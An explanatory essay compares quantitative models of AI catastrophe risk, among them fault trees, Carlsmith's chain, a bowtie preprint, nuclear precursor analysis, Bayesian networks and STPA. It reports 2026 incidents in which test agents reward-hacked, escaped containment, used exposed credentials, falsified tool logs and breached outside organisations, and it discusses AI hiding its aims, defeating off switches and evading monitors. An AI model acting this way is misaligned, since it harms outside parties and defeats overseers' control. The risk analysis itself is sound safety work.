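Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, worked backward from a global catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their fault tree, six conditions must all hold:

1. AI can reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself.
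2. People build a "seed AI" that is able to start this process.
3. Containment fails, and the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Only the second and third could happen on a particular date. The first is a fact about what is possible, and the others describe lasting conditions. Fault trees are allowed to mix events and conditions, but this one has no initiating event with a yearly frequency.

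The end state also comes later than loss of control. Barrett and Baum assume that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. A takeover by a superintelligence that then treated people well would count in a model whose end state was loss of control, but not in their tree.

The lower layers split each condition into possible causes. For example, people might build a seed AI from a new design or by copying a whole human brain in software. Most of the lists end with an "other" branch, which makes them formally complete, but anyone using the tree for calculations would have to give a probability to causes that nobody has named.

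Barrett and Baum marked two of the tree's junctions "AND/OR?" because they did not know how the safety measures below them combine. Reactor engineers can settle such questions by looking at the plant's drawings. The difference can be large. Suppose two measures each fail half the time, independently. If either is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, the goals become unsafe only if both measures fail, which has a probability of 25 percent. If both are needed, one failure is enough, and the probability is 75 percent. Barrett and Baum's account of containment is similarly ambiguous. They first write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then describe a catastrophe that requires both failures.

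### Putting numbers on the tree

The 2016 tree had no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum considered many of them too uncertain to quantify without much more research. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added illustrative probabilities and used them to compare the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Baum and colleagues chose the numbers themselves after reading both men's work, then weighted each view by how plausible they found it.

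| Condition | From Bostrom's arguments | From Goertzel's arguments | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

They set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1, so the 25 percent is the chance of catastrophe once somebody has built a seed AI, over no stated period. Baum and colleagues call it a likely overestimate, possibly by several orders of magnitude. If the chance that anyone builds a seed AI this century were 10 percent, the total chance of catastrophe would fall to 2.5 percent.

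Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about containment because they differ on whether a weak AI could hide bad aims. Bostrom expects that it could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Goertzel expects it to give itself away first, because keeping up many connected lies is difficult. Baum and colleagues gave Goertzel's view 90 percent of the weight on this point.

They also found that one safeguard can weaken another. Strict confinement makes it harder for an AI to escape, but may also keep it from learning what people value. If stricter confinement cut the chance that containment fails from 0.51 to 0.40 but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.55 to 0.70, the total risk would stay at 25 percent. An analyst who changed only the containment branch would report a reduction to 20 percent.

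### Carlsmith's chain

In a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith worked forward through six steps to an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
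| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

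The first three steps in Carlsmith's argument are lasting conditions, and the fourth is the first recognisable accident. An analyst could start an event tree at the fourth step and use the first three to estimate how often such accidents begin. The fourth step could cover many incidents, because Carlsmith adds up the damage from all the systems involved.

The fourth row gives a 14 percent chance of trillion-dollar damage by this route. Such damage is a useful intermediate outcome, of the kind that regulators use for reactors. The 40 percent in the next row corresponds to the estimate that about one core-damage accident in twelve leads to a large early release, although the reactor figure comes from detailed plant models and Carlsmith's from his own judgement.

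His 5.1 percent estimate averages about one in a thousand per year over the 49 years from 2021, but on his view the annual risk would be close to zero until the first step came true and much higher afterwards. He called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10 percent. Adding only ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps raises the total from 5 to 12 percent.

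### Multiplying many steps

Critics of such chains say that multiplying many uncertain steps nearly always yields a low number, whatever the subject. Some call this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a forecast of when very capable AI will arrive, multiplies the probabilities of seven events, including a 40 percent chance that people find a way for AI to learn faster than humans. It describes small probabilities as "nearly guaranteed" once a reader accepts this structure. Carlsmith grants that adding premises lowers the final probability, and he calls his own estimates lower bounds.

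Multiplying probabilities is a valid method. The frequency of the invented station blackout is also a product, and adding more steps to that sequence would do no harm if the probabilities were right. But people seldom adjust their guesses to the number of steps. Suppose a forecaster splits a step with a probability of 40 percent into two. Each half would need a probability of about 63 percent to keep the combined probability the same. If the forecaster is unsure about both and gives each 50 percent, the combined probability falls to 25 percent, although nothing about the world has changed.

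Chains also leave out branches that a nuclear analyst would follow to the end in an event tree and include in the total. In Carlsmith's third step, there is a 60 percent chance that safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe ones. About 31 percent of all possible futures leave the chain at that point, and the calculation includes no catastrophes of this kind from them. But people can build unsafe systems even when safe ones are available. If 5 percent of those futures ended in the same catastrophe, the total would rise from 5.1 to 6.7 percent.

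The opposite error is to add routes that are really the same route, which makes the total too high.

### A bowtie with six threats

A June 2026 preprint, not peer reviewed, combines a fault tree and an event tree in a bowtie diagram. The central event is the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. The fault tree on the left shows its causes, and the event tree on the right shows its consequences. Each of six threats has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. The last column gives the product of the preprint's central values.

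| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that every barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 0.15 | 0.108 | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 | 0.110 | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real aims | 0.20 | 0.135 | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 0.12 | 0.124 | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off switches | 0.14 | 0.156 | 2.2% |
| People use obedient AI as a weapon | 0.10 | 0.248 | 2.5% |
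| Total, before rounding | | | 12.4% |

The preprint also reports 1,000 calculations with each input drawn at random from a range. The median result was 12.8 percent, and 90 percent of the results fell between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

Adding the rows assumes that no two threats are part of the same sequence. But a single system could hide its aims, gather resources and then defeat its off switches. Those three rows contribute 6.9 of the 12.4 percentage points. If they always occurred as one sequence, they would contribute about 2.7 points, and the total would be about 8 percent.

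Several of the threats are also odd choices of initiating event. Hidden aims are a lasting condition rather than an event. A defeated off switch is a failed safeguard, and the same row also lists redundant off switches as a barrier. In the last row, which supplies a fifth of the total, the AI does what its users want, so it is hard to see how anyone has lost control of it.

The inputs have less support than their precision implies. The preprint's appendix cites books, surveys and earlier reports, but marks many values as inferred by the authors, with no direct quotation. The 60 percent failure rate for isolating an AI rests partly on accounts of a role-playing game in which one person, playing the AI, tries to persuade another to let it out. The appendix also cites Carlsmith for a 65 percent chance that power-seeking AI resists shutdown, but his two 65 percent estimates are for the chance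 that people will be able to build such systems and the chance that some of them will seek power and do great damage.

Other inputs come from published estimates of the final risk, such as Toby Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI. The preprint then cites agreement with expert estimates as support for its result, but this agreement is partly circular because some of those estimates went into the calculation.

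The reported range is narrow because the simulation draws every input separately, so a high value for one tends to cancel a low value for another. But an expert who is too optimistic about one threat is probably too optimistic about the others. Moving all six starting probabilities together in the paper's sensitivity test gave 8.2 percent at the low end and 17.9 percent at the high end, both outside the reported range. With every input at its lowest value the result is about 4 percent, and with every input at its highest it is about 30 percent.

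The right-hand side lists six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, with severities between 7 and 10 on a ten-point scale. According to the preprint, the expected severity if control is lost is only 1.85, because measures to limit the damage work well. But its formula already multiplies every consequence by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Without that factor the figure is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the consequences also overlap. The 1.85 is therefore not evidence that a loss of control would be mild.

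### Pathway lists in developers' reports

Developers' risk reports list pathways by which a model could cause serious harm and give qualitative reasons to think each one unlikely. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a structure for reports on models that staff use inside the company, with separate arguments about a model that misbehaves on its own and a rogue insider who misuses it. Each argument considers factors such as motive (whether the model or insider is inclined to cause harm) and means (whether they are able to).

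These factors would be branches in a tree. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is inclined to sabotage the company's work, and a 1 percent chance that such a model could get past the monitoring. The combined chance is one in a thousand. If the next model is no more inclined to sabotage but could certainly get past the monitoring, the chance rises to one in ten. The paper warns that arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm are the most likely to weaken as models improve. A reader of a risk report therefore needs to know which factor supports its conclusion.

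Motive and means are lasting conditions, so a report built on them can support a judgement about one model over its time in use, but gives no yearly frequency. The risks from separate pathways also have to be added up, since eight pathways at just under 1 percent each come to almost 8 percent.

The paper also allows a developer to argue from marginal risk, using AI systems already available to the public as the baseline. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases are not meant to search comprehensively for ways that harm could occur, so readers should not expect a complete list of pathways.

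### Near misses in nuclear power

Nuclear analysts learn about accidents that have not happened by studying real events that could have led to them. In a precursor analysis, they mark everything that failed in the event as failed in the risk model and leave the other probabilities unchanged. The model then gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage, given those failures. The NRC treats an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

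Suppose the invented plant loses outside power while one of its two generators is under repair. The other generator starts, the crew restores power, and nobody is hurt. But that generator had a 2 percent chance of failing by itself and a 0.16 percent chance of failing because of bad fuel. If it had failed, the crew would have had a one in ten chance of missing the deadline for restoring power. The chance of core damage was therefore about 0.0022, compared with 0.0002 when both generators are available, and the event would count as a significant precursor.

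Analysts can also use these results to estimate a frequency. If a group of plants had ten such events in 200 reactor-years, the estimated core damage frequency from this kind of event would be 10 × 0.0022 ÷ 200, or about one in 9,000 per reactor-year. Analysts can calculate this even if no core has melted, but they need a record of near misses, a count of operating time, and a model of what could have happened next.

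### Two disclosures from 2026

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) summarises the public accounts. The events began when agents facing difficult or impossible tasks looked for other ways to raise their scores, which researchers call reward hacking.

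Several barriers then failed. The agents reached the internet from a test that was supposed to isolate them, found exposed credentials, and communicated through unapproved channels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages. It found that about 700 of these agents joined the intrusion.

Other barriers held. Agents that tried to hide their actions managed to falsify the records of their tool use in only about 7 percent of attempts. Hugging Face disabled an affected service and removed the agents' access, which stopped the sequence. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

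The 7 percent figure gives some support to Goertzel's expectation that AI systems would be clumsy liars at first. It cannot settle his disagreement with Bostrom, which is about systems too good at deceit for investigators to detect the attempt.

The second disclosure came on 30 July, when Anthropic reported that three of its models had breached three real organisations in tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The sequences started in tests that staff had misconfigured, so the barrier that failed was the boundary of the test environment. In one case, a model's malicious software package on a public code-sharing site ran on 15 systems. A precursor analysis would need to establish why it stopped at 15. If a defence stopped it, that defence would probably work again, but if few people happened to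 download the package, a similar one might spread much further next time.

Both companies' incidents began during testing, an operating state that a risk model limited to public release would leave out.

Whether the Hugging Face breach was a loss of control depends on what "promptly" means. The agents were acting outside their authority, and OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until about a week after it ended. The breach would probably be an end state under a rule that counted any agent able to break its limits for a day without its operator stopping it, but a precursor under one that counted only agents still running after an order to stop.

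Suppose an analyst chooses the second rule, with agents surviving on outside computers as the end state, and uses invented probabilities. Hugging Face fails to remove the agents one time in ten, OpenAI then fails to shut them down one time in 50, and the agents then manage to keep themselves running elsewhere one time in 100. The chance that the breach would have reached the end state is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 50,000. By the NRC's standard this would be a precursor but not a significant one. Unlike the reactor calculation, this one uses no operating records.

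### A chain based on the breach

Ozer and colleagues modelled the Hugging Face sequence as five steps: an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes its test environment, obtains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and avoids detection. A run counts as an incident only if all five happen. The model has a better starting point than the others in this section because its first step is an event that a developer could find in its logs. Each simulated run draws the agent's capability, the difficulty of its task and the strength of the controls at random. The simulation included 100,000 runs for each set of controls.

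| Controls | Simulated runs that end in an outside incident |
|---|---|
| All weak | 2.5% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1% |
| All strong | 0.3% |

In these results, several moderate improvements multiply. When five steps each succeed 48 percent of the time, the chance that all five succeed is about 2.5 percent, and at 31 percent each it is 0.3 percent. Ozer and colleagues assumed all the inputs and state that the percentages have no meaning outside the model, because there is no real frequency to compare them with.

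The paper's sensitivity check varied every coefficient by up to 25 percent, 300 times. Strong controls at every layer had the lowest risk each time, and weak controls the highest. This ranking was almost guaranteed, because the model assumes that better controls reduce risk, and multiplying a coefficient by a number between 0.75 and 1.25 cannot change its sign. The size of the reduction, between 74 and 98 percent, is more informative than the ranking.

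As another check, Ozer and colleagues compared the model with an experiment in which AI models completed a series of steps leading to tampering with their own rewards in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 percent. The model's figure for weak controls is 18 times higher. They claim only that the two are not obviously incompatible. This is a loose test, since the experimenters designed their trials to encourage tampering.

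The simulation also treats runs as independent, which is a poor fit for a swarm whose agents can share what they find. If each of 1,200 agents had a separate 2.5 percent chance of causing an incident, about 30 would do so. In July, about 700 took part after agents had shared their findings. Once one agent has found a way out, whether it can tell the others matters more than how many agents there are.

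### What a rate would need

To estimate how often agents start sequences like these, analysts would need the number of agent runs as well as the number of incidents. Suppose developers disclose 5 breaches in one year and 25 in the next. The rate rose fivefold if the number of runs didn't change, but it stayed at one breach per two million runs if runs grew from 10 million to 50 million. Analysts cannot determine which happened from published incidents alone, and developers do not routinely publish how many runs they conduct with access to tools.

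Developers would also need common rules for what to report and how to count it, including whether 700 agents in one attack are one incident or 700, and whether an escape that touches no outside system counts. Near misses matter most, because they are more common than breaches and show how often each barrier holds. California requires developers to report a loss of control only when someone is hurt, which excludes near misses.

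Even a good count would include only the incidents somebody noticed. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, it might have been recorded late or not at all. Developers could estimate the share they miss by planting agents that deliberately break rules and counting how many the monitors catch. If monitors caught 40 of 50 planted agents, 20 recorded incidents would suggest about 25 real ones, provided the real agents were no better at hiding than the planted ones.

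The published models compare as follows.

| Model | Starting point | Steps | End state | Result | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | None; works backward from catastrophe | Six conditions that must all hold | Global catastrophe from superintelligence | No number | None |
| Baum and colleagues | A seed AI exists (condition) | Three of the same six, with the others set to 1 | The same | 25%; 10% or 51% on one expert's views | The researchers' reading of two experts |
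| Carlsmith | Highly capable AI becomes feasible (condition) | Six, each given the earlier ones | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | 5%, later above 10% | His own judgement |
| Bowtie preprint, June 2026 | Six overlapping threats (mostly conditions) | Two or three barriers per threat, then six consequences | Loss of control by 2070, and its severity | 12.8% | Inferred from surveys, books and reports |
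| Developers' reports, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes them | A model or insider with a motive (condition) | Factors such as motive and means | Serious harm from internal use | An argument in words | The developer's evidence |
| Ozer and colleagues | An agent takes a forbidden shortcut (event) | Five, which must all happen | A security incident outside the test | 0.3% to 2.5% of simulated runs | Assumed for comparing controls |

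## Linked steps, adaptive attackers and other model forms

As in the station blackout example, each probability in an event tree must describe only the cases that reach that branch. The chance that steps A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B given A). Many analysts measure the steps separately and use P(A) × P(B) instead. This works when the steps are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one would not change the estimate for the other. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified.

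With AI, the assumption that steps are independent usually fails for one of two reasons. Skilled attackers do better than unskilled ones at most steps, and a capable model helps with several steps at once. For instance, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

### Two kinds of attacker

The hosted model's figure of 0.002 billion-dollar attacks a year assumes that 2 percent of attackers who get past the safeguards succeed. A developer would struggle to measure that rate directly, because few people get through and they do not report back. It would be easier to recruit a typical mix of people, give them the model without safeguards, and count how many can complete an attack on a test network. Suppose 2 percent succeed in this trial, and 5 percent of the same mix of people get past the safeguards in a separate test. The product is 0.05 × 0.02 =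 0.001 per attempt, as before.

In a variation on this example, a tenth of the attempts come from skilled attackers, who get past the safeguards 32 percent of the time and complete the attack 11 percent of the time. The other attackers get past them 2 percent of the time and complete the attack 1 percent of the time. The averages are still 5 percent and 2 percent, so both tests would give the same results as before.

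| Attackers | Attempts a year | Get past safeguards | Succeed | Cause over $1 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 20 | 6.4 | 0.704 | 0.00704 |
| Others | 180 | 3.6 | 0.036 | 0.00036 |
| All | 200 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.0074 |

The chance that an attempt passes both steps is 0.0037 instead of 0.001, which raises the yearly rate from 0.002 to 0.0074, or from one disaster every 500 years to one every 135. Skilled people make a tenth of the attempts but account for 64 percent of the bypasses, so the success rate after a bypass is 7.4 percent. An analyst who put 0.074 on that branch would get the right total without knowing that there were two groups.

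In general, the chance of both steps equals the product of the averages plus their covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together across attackers. Here that is 0.001 + 0.0027. The two averages alone are consistent with any yearly figure from zero, if no one who got through could complete an attack, to 0.04, if everyone able to complete an attack also got through.

A model's capability can link steps in the same way. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a developer thinks its next model is equally likely to give attackers a 70 percent chance at each step or a 10 percent chance at each step. The attack's overall chance of success is the average of 0.7⁵ and 0.1⁵, or about 8.4 percent. Averaging the chance at each step first, to 40 percent, and then multiplying the five averages gives about 1 percent, which is too low. The 8.4 percent reflects the developer's uncertainty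 about the model, since attacks with the finished model will succeed either about 17 percent of the time or almost never.

Dependence lowers the total when any one of several routes would be enough, as with the overlapping threats in the bowtie preprint.

An expert's optimism or pessimism also links their estimates for different steps, so the order of averaging matters. If one expert gives two steps 50 percent each and another gives them 10 percent each, averaging across experts first yields 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, while multiplying each expert's own numbers first yields (25 + 1) / 2 = 13 percent. Murray and colleagues use the second order in their cyber models, carrying out the whole calculation with one expert's estimates at a time and then combining the results.

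### Shared causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear analysts have dealt with linked failures for decades. In the invented plant, a shared fuel tank made the two generators five times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches*, name three standard ways to estimate such common-cause failures from plant records.

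The simplest common-cause model uses a beta factor, the share of one component's failures that come from a cause disabling the whole group. Each generator in the invented plant fails 2 percent of the time by itself and 0.16 percent of the time from bad fuel, so its beta factor is 0.16 ÷ 2.16, or about 7 percent. The multiple Greek letter model adds factors for larger groups, so it can represent a shared cause that disables two of four pumps but not all four. The alpha-factor model uses the shares of all recorded failure events in which exactly one component failed, exactly two failed, and so on.

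When diesel generators in a pair fail while running, about 1.4 percent of failure events involve both, based on the American industry value of 0.0138. If the same share applied to starting the generators in the invented plant, shared causes would disable both in about 0.00056 of cases, more than the 0.0004 expected from coincidence.

Bui and colleagues consider the records behind such factors sparse, open to interpretation and slow to reflect new equipment or better maintenance. New reactor designs have almost no records. The researchers instead simulated how vibration and poor repairs crack one brass coupling in a generator's oil system over 40 years, in 12-hour steps. The simulation gave an alpha factor of about 0.0023 for that coupling, well below the industry value. But the coupling accounted for only one of 52 recorded failures, so including the simulated result lowered the overall factor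 only from 0.0138 to 0.0136. A detailed model of one cause can therefore show what links the failures while barely changing the total. Most of the uncertainty in the simulated factor came from the chance that crews repair the coupling badly.

AI developers could collect better data on linked safeguards because they can run thousands of tests. In the earlier estimate, the hosted model failed to refuse 25 percent of serious attempts, and a second model failed to catch 20 percent of harmful answers. Testers can measure the link by sending the same 1,000 prompts through both layers and counting those that get past both. If the layers were independent, there would be about 50. If there were 120, the combined failure rate would be 12 percent instead of 5, and the yearly figure for billion-dollar attacks would be 0.0048, assuming 2 percent of attackers who got through succeeded.

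Attackers look for prompts that beat every layer of an AI system's protection at once, whereas bad fuel is no more likely to reach a plant because its generators share a tank. Routine tests may remove most of a reactor's shared faults in time, as Kee and Cheng argue, but tests of an AI system would remove a shared weakness only if testers found it before attackers did and the developer could then repair it.

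### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Attackers can retry, so a safeguard's failure rate on single requests may understate their chance of success. Suppose a developer finds that its safeguards fail for 5 percent of single requests. If each request had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. But if one attacker in 20 knows a trick that always works and the rest never succeed, extra requests would not help and the rate would stay at 5 percent. An event tree can account for retries if the analyst defines an attempt as a whole campaign, as the running example does, and measures the safeguards over whole campaigns.

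Attackers also switch targets. Suppose half of all firms improve their defences and cut an attacker's chance of success from 2 percent to 1 percent. An analyst who averages over firms would report a fall to 1.5 percent. But if attackers can recognise the better-defended firms and avoid them, the rate stays at 2 percent. The analyst can add a branch for the type of target, with a probability for each type, but must update those probabilities whenever attackers change their preferences, because the tree doesn't predict such changes.

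Defenders respond during an attack and between attacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that one attack can last for weeks, with each side reacting to the other. Ten such moves with two outcomes each would give a tree 1,024 routes, so in practice an analyst has to combine them into one branch for whether the defenders remove the attacker in time. The analyst can handle slower changes, such as a new filter or attack method, by updating the tree. But participants in the workshop doubted that risk modellers and evaluators have enough staff and money to keep up.

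Adding branches doesn't help with an opponent that finds a route nobody has listed. Suppose a test environment has six known ways out, five with barriers that fail 1 percent of the time and one with a barrier that fails 10 percent of the time. An agent that picked one at random would escape 2.5 percent of the time, and one that tried all six would escape about 14 percent of the time if the barriers failed independently. An analyst can put either figure in the tree, depending on how the agent behaves. The analyst has no figure for a seventh route that only the agent has discovered, and a more capable agent is more likely to discover one. Frequent updates would add that route only after somebody had used it.

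Other industries limit this problem by combining estimates with fixed requirements. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all use deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events alongside probabilities for the rest. A simple example for AI is a test machine with no network connection, which closes every network route, including those that nobody has listed, although a person could still carry a copy of the model out. Touzet and colleagues think that guarantees about the AI model's own behaviour are mostly out of reach today, because developers cannot inspect its internal logic as engineers inspect a design. They call for research into systems whose safety people can prove.

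### Bayesian networks

The example with two kinds of attacker is a small Bayesian network, with arrows from the attacker's skill to the chance of getting past the safeguards and to the chance of completing the attack. Each variable has a table of probabilities, and the tables hold five numbers in all (0.1, 0.32, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.01).

Analysts can use the network to reason from causes to effects or from effects to causes. If the developer learns that someone got past the safeguards, the probability that the person is skilled rises from 10 to 64 percent. If the attack then succeeds, it rises to 95 percent. An event tree with separate branches for the two groups contains the same information. The network needs fewer probabilities than the tree when many variables share a few causes, because the analyst fills in one table for each variable instead of a probability for every branch on every route.

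In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to set limits on risk. They found that many of the cyber thresholds in developers' safety frameworks depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and that few include a probability. Their proposed network starts from a description of an unacceptable outcome, in which AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond or transforms the threat rapidly. They break this description into measurable variables. The final variable could have four states (low, medium, high and intolerable), and a developer or regulator could act once the probability of the intolerable state passed a chosen level.

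The paper illustrates the idea with phishing, using variables such as how accessible AI models are, how convincing their messages are, how well countermeasures work and how much the volume of attacks has grown. There is some evidence for several of these. In one trial the paper cites, 54 percent of people clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written. That matched the rate for messages by human experts, while the rate for ordinary phishing was 12 percent. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025.

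Multiplying these increases to get an eighteenfold rise in clicks would mean little, because the click rate comes from personalised messages in a trial, while the count covers phishing of every kind, with or without AI. An analyst using a network has to state which attacks each number describes and what else could have caused the increase, but still lacks the share of the 1.13 million attacks that used AI.

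Networks can also combine opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a set of observations, with a larger set for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks safeguards fail 5 percent of the time, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 100 attempts. The developer then records 30 failures in 300 real attempts. The updated rate is (5 + 30) ÷ (100 + 300), or 8.75 percent. With a weight of 1,000 attempts it would be 6.2 percent, so the choice of weight affects the result considerably when data are scarce.

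The paper describes fault trees as too static for AI and says that Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with randomly drawn inputs, typically needs historical data. The objection to Monte Carlo simulation is weak, because Murray and colleagues draw their inputs from experts' estimates. They also use the simulation to calculate results from a Bayesian network, so the two methods work together.

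The main drawback of a Bayesian network is the number of probabilities it needs. A variable with five causes, each with three possible states, needs a table with 3⁵ = 243 rows, and few experts could fill that in reliably. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so to show attackers and defenders reacting to each other, an analyst has to copy the variables for each month or week, which multiplies the number of tables. Someone also has to keep reviewing the diagram as well as the numbers, since new methods of attack may need new arrows.

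Checking the result is difficult, as it is for other AI risk models. Jackson and colleagues propose, among other tests, giving a network only the data from before a known incident and seeing whether it would have predicted the incident. One candidate is a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A few such cases could show that a network is bad, but they could not confirm a probability of one in a thousand.

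### Looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that engineers use in aviation, cars and railways. The method treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of component failures, according to *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts it to AI trained by trial and error. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA for AI and offered a guideline for examining how organisations develop and run AI systems.

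Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, for instance, lists eight hazards for loss of control, including safeguards that do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, the commands each controller can give and the information it gets back. For each command, they ask how it could become unsafe, and then why that might happen.

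*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the hosted model in the running example, where the command is to suspend a customer's account.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Monitors flag an attacker, but the account stays open |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The developer suspends a security team that is repairing a flaw |
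| It comes at the wrong time | The suspension comes after the attacker has a working exploit |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The suspension ends after a day and the attacker returns |

The late suspension may have happened even though every part worked as designed, because the information travelled too slowly. The filter may have flagged the attacker correctly and put the case in a weekly report, and the reviewer may have acted on the day the report arrived. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws attention to losses in which each component operates properly. A fault tree built from failed parts could easily leave them out. An event tree might include the suspension as a branch that fails 20 percent of the time, without showing that a daily report would fix the delay.

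Mylius tried STPA on an AI agent that a developer uses for its own research. He found technical, human and organisational causes that an unstructured search could miss, though he did not claim that only STPA could find them. He recommends it as a check on threat models and safety cases, beginning with a pilot by one or two people. To show the effort involved, he cites a Google study of service reliability in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found a set of defects. Fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

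*RL-STPA* calls STPA a worst-case method because it identifies commands that could lead to harm in bad conditions without estimating how often those conditions arise. A regulator therefore could not compare its results with a limit of 0.01 attacks a year, and a developer could not use it alone to choose between two safeguards of similar cost. Mylius argues, however, that qualitative expert judgement may suit risks with little data and no precedent. STPA also depends on its diagram, so an agent that opens a channel nobody drew is as much a problem for it as for an event tree. But an analyst who asks what each controller can and cannot observe is more likely to notice that the channel is possible.

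### Simulating attackers and defenders

An agent-based simulation is a computer program that represents each participant separately and lets them interact. The participants are called agents whether or not they use AI. For the running example, an analyst could simulate 50 attackers with different skills and budgets, several developers and a few thousand firms. Attackers who failed would try another model or firm, and firms would patch their software after hearing of an attack. The analyst would estimate the frequency of disasters by counting them over many simulated years.

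This approach can represent retries, switching and feedback without a separate branch for each combination. Jackson and colleagues mention it in the workshop report as an alternative to static models. However, the analyst has to write rules for every participant, and there is little evidence on how criminals choose their targets or how long they persist. For example, a rule that attackers always move to the weakest firm will make better defences at half the firms appear useless.

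Estimating the rate of rare events also takes long simulation runs. At a rate of 0.002 disasters a year, 10,000 simulated years would contain about 20 disasters, and chance alone would often change that count by four or five. Kee and Cheng, whose reactor simulations have the same drawback, add that a distribution of possible histories is harder to interpret than a single core damage frequency. Simulations are probably most useful for testing whether a safeguard would still help after attackers had responded to it.

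### Fewer parameters, more models

The workshop report gives a practical reason to keep models simple. Every pair of parameters in a model may be linked, and n parameters form n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Including every link in a ten-parameter model would require 45 more numbers, most of them with no data behind them. Uncertainty about these numbers could outweigh the benefit of including them. A copula, one of the tools that Touzet and colleagues review, joins separate probability distributions, but somebody still has to choose the strength of the dependence between them.

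Many of the workshop participants doubted that more detailed models are worthwhile with present data. A detailed model can look accurate even when its result depends heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Rough estimates from several weak sources may at least give the right order of magnitude.

A risk model can stay simple without assuming that its steps are independent. In a chain of ten steps, one shared cause, such as whether the attacker is skilled, can account for much of the dependence. This approach takes 21 numbers, one for the share of attackers who are skilled and two for each step, giving the probability of success for skilled and unskilled attackers. Specifying an average for each step and a link between each pair of steps would take 55. The simpler approach is reliable only if the steps are roughly independent among skilled attackers and among unskilled ones.

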